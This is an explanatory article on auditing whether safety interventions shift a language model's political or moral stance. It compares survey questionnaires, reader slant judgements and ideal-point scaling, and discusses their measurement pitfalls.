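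Hagendorff doesn't consider the expected kind of shift a fault. He objects to the word "bias" because it implies the model has departed from an ideal of neutrality, and he believes a truly neutral model would be indifferent to harm. In his view, developers who try to remove the lean are working against alignment and may give misinformation the same weight as fact.

Others have good reasons to disagree with Hagendorff. Many of the researchers he criticises worry that a chatbot used by millions of people could influence elections or narrow the range of opinion. Meta has said it wants its Llama models to articulate both sides of contentious issues. Fisher and colleagues agree with Hagendorff that complete neutrality is impossible, but argue that developers can still approximate it. Someone can also want a chatbot to stop insulting people without agreeing to a change in what it says about immigration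 policy.

Foreseeing a shift doesn't make it acceptable, and an unforeseen shift could be an improvement, so it helps to ask whether the shift was necessary. If the developers can remove just as many insults with another version of the intervention that doesn't change the answers about immigration, the original shift was avoidable, even if they had predicted it. If every version that removes the insults also changes those answers, they have to decide whether fewer insults are worth the change.

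## Can questionnaires detect a shift?

To find the version of an intervention that changes a model's opinions least, developers need to measure the change. Most researchers use questionnaires written for people. These can detect a large shift, but their scores also change when a model agrees more often regardless of the statement, declines more questions or handles the answer format differently. Until developers rule out those causes, a changed score is weak evidence that the model's opinions have changed.

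### Three questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. For each statement, the respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. The test's website doesn't publish the weights, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked out the weights from the resulting scores (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026).

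The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* has 30 questions about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People first rate how relevant various considerations are when they judge right and wrong, then rate their agreement with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) gave the questionnaire to several chat models 20 times each. All except Llama 2 7B scored high on care and fairness and lower on the other three, as American liberals do.

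The World Values Survey is a cultural instrument with a much stronger scientific basis. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers often use answers to ten of its questions, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion, to place a country or a model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values.

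### Answers without a forced choice

The best-known criticism of these tests comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found that a model's Political Compass answers depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed used a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of the given answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never picked an answer. Even the most compliant, a Mistral model, failed to pick one about a quarter of the time.

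They then tried stronger instructions, including a claim that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. This worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on GPT-4, and it made the Llama 2 models less likely to answer. A forced score therefore describes how a model behaves under an instruction that few users would give and that affects models differently.

Small changes in wording changed the results too. The researchers rephrased only the question in front of the 62 statements, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Between two of these phrasings, GPT-3.5 moved 1.7 points to the left and 2.5 points towards the libertarian end, which is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

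In their last experiment, the researchers asked these two models to take a clear stance on each statement in a longer piece of writing, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, a model that had usually agreed in the multiple-choice format usually disagreed in prose, and the reverse never happened. Most of these changes moved the scores to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions.

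The one-way pattern suggests that much of this apparent political shift comes from the models' tendency to disagree when they answer in prose. The researchers labelled a sample of 200 open replies by hand, and 79% disagreed with the statement. If a model disagrees more often with everything, its score will move in whichever direction the questionnaire assigns to disagreement. Nobody had altered either model, so the change of format alone produced a difference that an audit could mistake for an off-target shift.

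Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other conditions. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected the scores. Letting a model reason in free text before it chose an answer also changed its position.

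Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven models in 14 languages, wording the question around each statement in 11 ways. Larger models usually gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers, but a single model's answers often varied with the language. For Aya-Expanse-32B, social scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 pairs of languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable answer less than 1% of the time in English and about 29% of the time in Russian. An audit in English could therefore miss a shift that affects Russian speakers, but auditing Llama in Russian would leave many more answers missing.

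### Better questions and open answers

Some of the instability may come from the Political Compass Test itself. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test's makers have published little about how they developed or tested its statements. Some of the statements are loaded, and one is about astrology. The paper compares the test with political questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, whose makers document how they design and test their questions.

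They took 89 statements from these sources and had GPT-4 write two new versions of each, one with the same meaning and one from the opposite political side. They gave all three versions to 11 models, three times with each of ten introductions, which produced 88,110 responses. Nine of the introductions let the model answer in its own words. A classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

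To score a model, they first calculated how much more often it agreed than disagreed with the statements from each side:

*B = P(agree) − P(disagree)*

They then combined the two results:

*bias = (B_right − B_left) / 2*

A negative number means the model leans left. A model that agrees with everything has *B* = 1 for both sides, so its bias is zero. This is a big advantage over the Political Compass Test, where Debevc and colleagues found that constant agreement can push a model towards the edge of the chart.

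The models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally leaned left on both sets of questions, but the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some, especially GPT-3.5. The two sets ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones. Wording may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect support from society, which counts as right-leaning. It also agreed with a survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-leaning, though a person could hold both opinions.

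Better questions and open answers didn't remove the sensitivity to wording. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-leaning with one introduction and strongly right-leaning with another. The classifier could also distort a before-and-after comparison. Faulborn and colleagues discarded every response that it labelled with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. If an intervention made a model's replies more hedged, the classifier would probably label them with less confidence, and the researchers would discard a different set of responses than before.

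Writing opposite statements is also harder than it sounds. As the opposite of a survey statement that it is good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, GPT-4 wrote that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who cooperates with parliament. Someone could consistently reject both, for example because they want a weak executive or because they think "crucial" is too strong.

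### Do moral and cultural scores predict behaviour?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. One way to check it is to compare the scores with behaviour outside the test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* and established tests of sexism and racism.

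When the researchers rephrased the test questions, most models changed their answers about as often as people did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more of the models' answers, although it barely affects people. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers after the reversal.

Jung and colleagues found weak or negative correlations between the models' test scores and their behaviour. To measure behaviour related to morality, they asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and had GPT-4o judge which moral concerns the advice favoured. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with stereotypically feminine praise. The researchers suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions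 may trigger safeguards that an ordinary writing task doesn't.

This is a serious problem for ranking models, but an audit compares a model with an altered copy of itself. A questionnaire that ranks 17 models badly could still detect a change in one of them. An audit would need evidence that a change in one model's score goes with a change in its advice, which Jung and colleagues didn't test. Their explanation also suggests that the score could mislead. A safety intervention might make the safeguards more sensitive, which would improve the questionnaire score without changing the letters.

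Cultural scores have similar problems. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten cultural-map questions to 12 models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

*NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture*

Here *σ_seed* is the variation across repeats of the same prompt, *σ_prompt* is the variation across 30 versions of the instructions, and *σ_culture* is the spread between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 42% of cases, and the question about abortion was the least reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is about the distance between some countries.

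How much noise an audit can tolerate depends on the size of the shift, and a narrow intervention may well cause a shift smaller than the differences between models. Suppose rephrasing a question typically changes a model's rating of abortion by one point on a ten-point scale. A single comparison then couldn't distinguish a shift of 0.3 points from noise, though an average over many phrasings might.

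An intervention could also change which opinions a model combines without changing its average answer to any question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) examined how answers to different questions correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a bigger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models many times and calculated these correlations for each model. A Mistral model came closest to Americans' average answers, but its correlations differed from theirs far more than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other.

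His results also depended on how he generated the answers. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering, its average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022 if he sampled each word according to its probability and 0.188 if he always took the most probable word. The largest difference between any two countries he compared was 0.069. An audit that changed this setting between its two measurements could therefore record a "shift" larger than the gap between Germany and Iran.

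### When neutral training moves the score

The most direct evidence on whether questionnaires can detect an unintended shift comes from *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, grouped into pairs of one neutral and one political dataset for the same kind of task. The pairs contrasted scientific papers with news stories (both for summarising), film reviews with political news articles, general conversations with political ones, and mathematics problems with political questions and answers.

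The researchers collected 2,693 Political Compass results from the original and fine-tuned models, using ten phrasings and several generation settings. Training on the neutral datasets caused a statistically significant shift in about 80% of comparisons, and training on the political datasets did so in about 75%. The largest shift, 4.28 points on the economic scale, came from training Mistral on summaries of scientific papers. Training it on political news summaries moved the score by 2.36 points.

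Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference to the outcome. Their results support this only for how often the scores moved. The same model frequently ended up with different scores after training on neutral data than after training on political data. Gemma's economic score, for example, barely changed after training on film reviews but moved by about 1.5 points after training on news articles.

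They also doubt that the scores are valid measures of political bias if neutral training can change them, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematics. They may be right, because a model trained to write summaries might handle multiple-choice questions differently, and some of the fine-tuned models could no longer answer every statement. But neutral-looking data can also cause a real shift, as it did in the written responses about immigration that Bhatia and colleagues measured. The rates of agreement and refusal before and after training would help show which explanation is correct, but the paper reports only the final scores.

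A developer who sees a two-point shift after safety training can't assume that the safety examples caused it. They need a control, such as a second copy of the model trained on the same amount of neutral data in the same format.

### When a weak test can still measure a difference

A questionnaire might detect a shift in a model's political leaning even if it can't establish how left-leaning the model is, as long as the intervention doesn't change the questionnaire's errors.

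Using identical prompts before and after an intervention is a good idea, but it won't always cancel the error introduced by a prompt's phrasing. If that error were constant, fine-tuning would move the score by the same amount whichever phrasing the researchers used. The results of Kamal and colleagues allow a partial check of this. They found no significant departure from a constant error in Llama 3 and Falcon, but in Gemma and Mistral the size of the shift depended on the phrasing, on both the economic and the social scale.

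A change in how readily a model agrees causes a more systematic error. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 statements. Agreement is the left-leaning answer for 14 of them ("left-worded") and the right-leaning answer for the other 6 ("right-worded"). A model agrees with 60% of the left-worded statements and 40% of the right-worded ones, so its share of left-leaning answers is

*(14 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.6) / 20 = 60%*

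because it also gives a left-leaning answer whenever it *disagrees* with a right-worded statement. An intervention then makes the model agree 10 percentage points more often with everything. The share becomes

*(14 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.5) / 20 = 64%*

although the model's political stance hasn't changed. With ten statements of each kind, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other.

| | Agrees with left-worded | Agrees with right-worded | Left score, 14 and 6 statements | Left score, 10 and 10 statements |
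|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| After | 70% | 50% | 64% | 60% |

In general, if agreement rises by *δ* on *L* left-worded and *R* right-worded statements, the score moves by

*δ (L − R) / (L + R)*

The ten-point rise in the example is realistic for human surveys, since Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for acquiescence in people.

Developers can still use an unbalanced questionnaire by scoring each side separately and giving the two sides equal weight, as Faulborn and colleagues do. With the numbers above, their bias measure is −0.2 both before and after the change, even though one side has 14 statements and the other has 6. The score for the side with 6 statements will be less precise, though.

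Balancing left-worded and right-worded statements also fails to cancel out a tendency to agree when agreement is near its limit. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of ten left-worded statements and 40% of ten right-worded ones, which gives a left score of 77.5%. If its tendency to agree rises by ten points, agreement with the right-worded statements rises to 50%, but agreement with the left-worded ones can only reach 100%. The score drops to 75%, which looks like a small move to the right.

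Models often accept opposing statements. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), seven open-weight models agreed with statements from both sides in an average of 19.9% of topic-country combinations. Writing tasks can bring out a similar tendency. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six chatbots wrote about 107 neutrally presented proposals in Swedish politics, and none mostly argued against any proposal, though the researchers' choice of proposals may partly explain this. Other models tend to reject opposing statements. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), some models usually answered "no" both when asked whether an action was wise and when asked whether it was unwise.

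There is some evidence that training can alter these habits. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises an earlier study of nine models, which found that training on human feedback made them less sensitive to wordings that bias people's answers and more sensitive to other changes. If a safety intervention has a similar effect, the error will differ before and after it.

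### Why reversing the question may not be enough

Asking each question in both directions makes it possible to measure stance and response habits separately. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this to ten frontier models and 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificing one person to save others and assisted dying. Let *p₁* be the probability that a model favours an action when "yes" is the answer in favour, and *p₂* the probability when "no" is the answer in favour. Then

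*stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1*

*response bias = p₁ − p₂*

If a model favours the action 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, its stance is 0.2 (mildly in favour) and its bias towards "yes" is 0.6. An audit can calculate both numbers before and after an intervention to see which one changed.

The biases were large in some models. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a response bias of −0.91, close to the maximum. Huang varied the order of the options and traced most of this bias to the word "no" and the rest to the option's position.

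GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of bias in the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model leaned strongly towards whichever option affirmed the question (+0.42). A tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled each other out. If so, an intervention that changed only one of these tendencies could shift the questionnaire score even if the model's moral judgement stayed the same.

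Huang got more dependable results by avoiding such answers. He described two courses of action, let the model state its decision in its own words, and had a second model record which course it had chosen. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The stances also correlated well with those from a separate set of numerical ratings, with a median of 0.87. This format may work better than the open answers that Röttger and colleagues collected because it gives the model no statement to agree or disagree with. It could be adapted for politics by describing two policies and asking the model which it would choose.

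### Refusals and random answers

Refusals can change a model's score even if its other answers stay the same. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions about sexual morality and ten about the economy. A model gives left-leaning answers to nine of the first ten and five of the second, for a score of 70%. After a safety intervention, it declines all the questions about sexual morality and answers the rest as before. Its score falls to 50%, which looks like a large shift to the right. The score is also 50% if each refusal is counted as halfway between left and right.

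Models tend to refuse the most revealing survey questions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, always refused the question about national pride. The researchers excluded both models from their map instead of guessing the missing answers. They conclude that the better safety training suppresses opinions on contested topics, the less useful a survey becomes. An audit can at least report the refusal rate for each subject and compare scores only on questions the model answered both before and after the intervention, but it then can't measure the model's stance on the others.

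Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead of the survey's "how important is God", partly because AceGPT-7B often refused the original. The reworded question was the least reliable in the set, so they went back to the survey's version.

Damage to a model can also look like political moderation, because random answers average out near the centre. If strong steering makes a model answer half the statements at random, a score of −6 on the Political Compass Test's economic scale will move to about −3. An audit might mistake this reduced ability to answer for a shift towards the centre. Repeating the questions would help tell the two apart, since a centrist model should answer fairly consistently.

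Still, questionnaires do detect some real changes. Gurgurov and colleagues steered models towards different political positions, and the Political Compass scores moved as intended in several languages. Debevc and colleagues instructed models to play people from different parts of the political chart. Scores differed clearly between roles for larger models but less so for smaller ones. However, most models did not become more authoritarian when told to play an authoritarian left-winger. A developer could run the same kind of test before an audit. If telling a model to answer as a conservative barely changes its scores, then unchanged scores after a safety intervention are very weak evidence that its values stayed the same.

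### Asking readers instead

Another option is to ask people how politically slanted the model's replies seem. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this with 24 models from eight companies, using prompts on 30 political topics. 10,007 Americans compared pairs of replies without knowing which models had written them, making 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

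Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning Democratic. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

This approach avoids several problems with questionnaires. The models write ordinary replies, so they aren't forced to choose an answer, and no classifier has to decide what counts as left-leaning. It also suits a before-and-after audit, because developers can pair a reply from the original model with one from the altered model and ask readers which is further to the left. If the intervention changed nothing that readers notice, they should choose the altered model's reply about half the time. With 1,000 independent judgements, chance alone would rarely move that share below 47% or above 53%. In practice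 developers would need more judgements, since those by the same person or about the same reply aren't independent.

But perceived slant depends on the readers as well as the model. People in another country might judge the same replies differently, and readers can't easily notice an argument that a reply leaves out. They may also perceive slant in an accurate reply. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this last risk by choosing topics that depend mostly on values, and they caution that companies and policymakers shouldn't rely on perceptions alone.

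The main difficulty with interventions against toxicity is that a change in tone can be mistaken for a change in stance. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the replies became more ambivalent and readers perceived less slant. Readers might also perceive less slant in a model that has only become more polite. Developers can check for this by asking readers which position each reply takes and how slanted it seems. If readers say that replies from before and after the intervention both oppose higher immigration, but find the later ones less slanted, the intervention has probably changed the model's tone but not its stance.

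## How does ideal-point scaling work?

Ideal-point scaling estimates a political position from a pattern of votes or answers. It gives more weight to the items that best separate left from right, whereas a simple questionnaire score weights every answer equally. Political scientists developed it to study roll calls, which record how each legislator voted. Developers can apply it to a language model by treating the model's answers as votes.

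Voteview, a website that publishes such scores for the US Congress, compares the result in *About the project* to a road map on which the closeness of two legislators shows how similar their voting records are. The calculation doesn't use the content of the bills. Researchers label the ends of the map "left" and "right" afterwards, based on which legislators are there. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) describes the common criticism that the statistical model's assumptions impose their own meaning on "ideology". An estimated position therefore summarizes a voting pattern, and calling it conservative is an interpretation.

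### The two-parameter model

An ideal point is the policy an actor likes best, shown as a point on a line from left to right. Each vote offers two outcomes, and the actor tends to choose the nearer one. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that an actor's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance. If *θ* is the ideal point, *c* the conservative outcome and *l* the liberal one, the actor's preference for the conservative outcome is

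*(θ − l)² − (θ − c)² = 2(c − l) [θ − (c + l)/2]*

so the actor prefers the conservative outcome when *θ* lies to the right of the midpoint between the two.

Real legislators don't always choose the nearer outcome, so the model adds random error. With one common choice of error, the probability of a conservative answer is the logistic function of *a(θ − b)*:

*P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

- *θ* is the actor's ideal point, and higher values are more conservative.
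- *b* is the item's location, the position at which an actor is equally likely to give either answer.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, which is larger when the two outcomes are further apart or the votes less random.

For an actor one unit to the right of *b*, the probability of a conservative answer is 88% if *a* is 2, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. If *a* is zero, everyone gives each answer half the time, so the item reveals nothing about position. If *a* is negative, liberals are more likely than conservatives to give the answer labeled conservative. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* (Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues, 2005) lets the data determine the sign of *a* because the political labels on court cases are sometimes wrong.

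Exam designers use the same model, with *θ* as a student's ability and *b* as a question's difficulty.

### Estimating positions and items together

In a parliament, nobody knows the ideal points or the item values in advance. The 105th US Senate had 100 members and 534 votes that were not unanimous. With one *θ* for each senator and two item values for each vote, that makes 1,168 unknowns. Researchers could estimate either the ideal points or the item values from the votes if they knew the other, so the software starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the two.

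Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known program, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Bayesian item-response models, such as the one by Clinton and colleagues, start with a rough prior distribution for each unknown and use the votes to update it. They produce a range of plausible values for each unknown, so a researcher can calculate, for example, the probability that one judge is to the right of another.

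The two methods also make different assumptions about distant outcomes. In NOMINATE, an actor's satisfaction follows a bell curve, which is almost flat far from the ideal point, so someone far from both outcomes hardly cares which one wins. The Bayesian method uses squared distances, under which the same person would care a great deal. *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (Clinton and Jackman, 2009) reports that the two methods still nearly always agree, and differ mostly on actors at the extremes. Clinton and Jackman recommend the Bayesian method, which they helped develop, because it is easier to adapt.

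The choice may matter more in an audit than in Congress. NOMINATE's default settings drop any vote on which the losing side got less than 2.5%, and any legislator who voted fewer than 20 times. A short test, or one on which nearly every actor agrees, would therefore leave NOMINATE with little data.

### Why the scale needs anchors

Votes reveal only relative positions. The probabilities stay the same if researchers add 100 to every *θ* and every *b*, or if they multiply every *θ* and *b* by ten and divide every *a* by ten. Reversing the sign of every *θ*, *b* and *a* swaps left and right but also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

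Researchers settle this by convention. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing the positions of two senators, with the liberal Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Another option is to give the ideal points an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then separately choose which end represents the political right. Bafumi and colleagues advise basing that choice on someone clearly on one side, such as Justice Antonin Scalia. Requiring a centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor to have a positive score might not settle the direction, because her position is close to zero either way.

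A poorly chosen anchor can hide a shift completely. Suppose a company applies the same intervention to ten models, scales their answers separately before and after, and sets the average to zero each time. If every model moved one unit to the right, the two sets of scores would be identical. Published scores have similar limits, and Voteview warns that its House and Senate scores are not comparable with each other.

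### A worked example

Suppose a test has four items whose values are known. The table shows the probability of a conservative answer to each item at three positions.

| Item | *a* | *b* | *θ* = −1.06 | *θ* = −0.55 | *θ* = +0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 11% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 49% | 61% | 82% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 18% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 37% | 43% | 57% |

A model gives the conservative answer only on item 2. Its maximum-likelihood position is the *θ* that makes this exact set of answers most probable. Let *y* be 1 for a conservative answer and 0 for a liberal one. The probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the four answers, and setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives the estimating equation:

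*Σ a (y − P(θ)) = 0*

or, equivalently,

*Σ a P(θ) = Σ a y*

The right-hand side adds up the discriminations of the items that the model answered conservatively. Only item 2 counts here, so the sum is 1. The left-hand side is the expected total for an actor at *θ*. At *θ* = −1.06, it is 2 × 0.11 + 0.49 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 1, which matches the right-hand side, so the model's estimated position is −1.06.

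Now suppose an intervention makes the model give one more conservative answer, on either item 4 or item 1.

| Conservative answers | Simple count | Weighted total | Estimated *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 only | 1 | 1 | −1.06 |
| Items 2 and 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.55 |
| Items 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | +0.55 |

Switching to the conservative answer on either item 4 or item 1 raises the simple count by one, but the estimated shift is about 0.5 for item 4 and 1.6 for item 1. Many liberals also give the conservative answer on item 4, so a switch there is weak evidence of a move to the right. Few actors at −1.06 give the conservative answer on item 1, so a switch there is much stronger evidence.

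Because only the weighted total matters, different sets of answers can produce the same score. If the model switched to the liberal answer on item 2 and the conservative answer on item 3, the total would still be 1 and the model's position −1.06. An audit that reported only *θ* would miss both changes.

Four items are also far too few. The approximate standard error of an estimated position is

*SE = 1 / √[ Σ a² P(1 − P) ]*

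which is about 1.1 at −1.06 and 0.9 at +0.55. The difference between the two positions has a standard error of about 1.45, so even the larger shift could easily be chance. With 100 items, 25 like each of these, that standard error would fall to 0.29. A shift of 1.6 would then be unmistakable, though a shift of 0.5 would still be doubtful.

If a model gives only liberal answers, no finite position solves the equation, because the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is always positive. A Bayesian prior gives a finite answer by pulling estimates towards the middle, but this also shrinks the shifts. With a standard normal prior, the shift of 1.6 in the example becomes 0.84. The prior has less effect as the number of items grows, but a developer with a short test could mistake the reduced shift for evidence of a small side effect.

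### Scoring a model before and after

One way to place both versions of a model on the same scale is to estimate their positions and the item values together. Aldahoul and colleagues used this joint estimation for 32 language models and 15 Supreme Court justices, so the models' answers helped determine the item values. In a before-and-after audit, joint estimation would let the intervention affect the scale as well as the model's position on it.

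Fixed-item scoring avoids this by taking the scale from people:

1. Collect answers to the items from a large group of people, or use legislators' recorded votes.
2. Estimate the people's positions and the items' *a* and *b* together, with anchors.
3. Hold *a* and *b* fixed at those values.
4. Put the items to the model before and after the intervention, and solve the estimating equation for each version.
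5. Subtract the first position from the second.

The shift can then be compared with the distance between known politicians. If Kennedy is at −1 and Helms at +1, a shift of 0.5 is a quarter of the distance between them. The item values are estimates, but any errors in them affect the scores of both versions of the model, so they partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A developer with Bayesian estimates can measure the effect of the remaining error by repeating the calculation with many plausible sets of *a* and *b*.

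Political scientists use a similar design to test whether politicians' positions have changed. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* studied 70 senators who served in four consecutive Congresses. It treated one senator's votes in one Congress as a separate person's, gave every other senator a single position across all four Congresses, and repeated this for each senator and each Congress. On a scale from −1 to 1, Robert Byrd moved 0.42 to the left and Arlen Specter moved 0.40 to the right. Byrd's shift was nearly six times its standard error.

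Poole and colleagues measured each senator's shift as the gap between the senator's highest and lowest scores, and the average shift was 0.16. Random error alone would make that gap positive, so the average doesn't show that the typical senator moved. It is more useful as a baseline that a shift like Byrd's has to exceed. A developer could get a similar baseline by scoring the unmodified model several times.

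### What the scale assumes

The two-parameter model assumes that one main dimension explains the answers. This assumption works well for recent US Congresses. In the 106th House, the one-dimensional model of Clinton and colleagues correctly classified 89.9% of individual votes. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (Luque and Sosa, 2022) describes counting the items whose discrimination is indistinguishable from zero as a common check. If there are many, the answers probably depend on something besides left and right.

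Even on a single dimension, legislators can cast the same vote for opposite reasons. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 116th House. She and other left-wing Democrats sometimes vote against their party's bills in protest, and so vote the same way as Republicans. The standard model can't represent this, because in its formula the probability of a conservative vote only rises as a legislator moves right. A chatbot that rejected a small increase in the minimum wage as inadequate would likewise look more conservative than it is.

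Seo and colleagues solve this by letting the model treat a few votes as exceptions, which moves Ocasio-Cortez to the progressive wing. This is reasonable for protest votes but risky in an audit, because the answers that an intervention changed may look like exceptions. The method would then discount the effect that the developer wants to find.

The second assumption is that answers are independent once *θ* is known. Ten paraphrases of one question about abortion violate this assumption, because a model that gives a conservative answer to one will probably do so for the others, whatever its general position. The formula would treat the answers as ten separate pieces of evidence and give a standard error that is too small. Developers can average the ten answers into one, or keep them together as a group when they calculate the uncertainty.

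Handling refusals also requires an assumption. Clinton and Jackman treat abstentions as missing at random, meaning that an abstention is no evidence of how the legislator would have voted. If that holds for a chatbot, developers can leave out unanswered items without biasing the result. This is an advantage over a simple percentage, which refusals alone can change. But if the altered model declines mainly when it would have given a conservative answer, the scale will show a shift to the left even if only the model's refusals have changed.

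Fixed-item scoring depends most of all on measurement invariance, which here means that each item has the same *a* and *b* for the people whose answers set the scale and for the language model before and after the intervention. It is doubtful that people and language models share these parameters, since Libovický found that a language model's answers to different survey questions correlate differently from people's. An item that sharply separates liberals from conservatives among people may be a poor predictor of a chatbot's other opinions.

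An intervention can change a model's answers to particular items without shifting its position more generally. Suppose item 1 in the worked example mentions a minority group, and steering against toxicity changes how the model responds to any such mention. If its answer switches from liberal to conservative, its estimated position moves 1.6 to the right, although nothing else has changed. A developer can check for this using the other items. According to the table of probabilities, an actor who really moved from −1.06 to +0.55 should also become more likely to answer conservatively on item 2 (from 49% to 82%) and item 3 (from 11% to 39%). With dozens of items, the developer can compare such predictions with the observed changes, or leave out the suspicious items and recalculate the shift. If the shift disappears, it was probably specific to those items.

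A stronger habit of agreeing also breaks invariance. The left-worded and right-worded statements should have about the same total discrimination, so that the errors roughly cancel. Using equal numbers of each helps with a simple count but isn't enough here, because the items have different weights.

### Positions that do not fit on one line

Some actors hold combinations of views that one line can't describe. Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas, was conservative on most subjects but opposed American military involvement abroad. Researchers can add a second or third dimension, but nothing ties those dimensions to particular subjects, so they are hard to interpret.

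Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, instead let each legislator's position vary by issue. In the notation used above, their formula is

*P = logistic( a (θ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … − b) )*

where each *w* is the share of a bill's text that concerns one issue, and each *z* is how far the legislator moves left or right on that issue. For a bill entirely about health, the effective position is *θ* plus the health adjustment. They estimated the shares from the wording of the bills, using 74 issues based on subject labels from the Congressional Research Service. They also penalised large adjustments, on the assumption that most legislators depart from their usual position on only a few issues.

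For Ron Paul, the share of votes the model fitted correctly rose from 83.8% to 87.9%. The improvement across Congress was small. In the House of 2009–2010, the typical probability the model gave to a vote left out of the fitting rose from about 92.6% to 92.7%. The gain seems to come from the issue labels, since the model predicted worse when Gerrish and Blei shuffled them among the bills. The biggest improvements were on procedural votes, where legislators follow their party more closely than usual.

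Issue adjustments might matter more for language models because party discipline doesn't constrain their opinions. Suppose steering against toxicity moves a chatbot 0.6 to the left on immigration and 0.6 to the right on welfare. If the test gives both subjects equal weight, *θ* may stay the same, while the issue-adjusted positions show both shifts.

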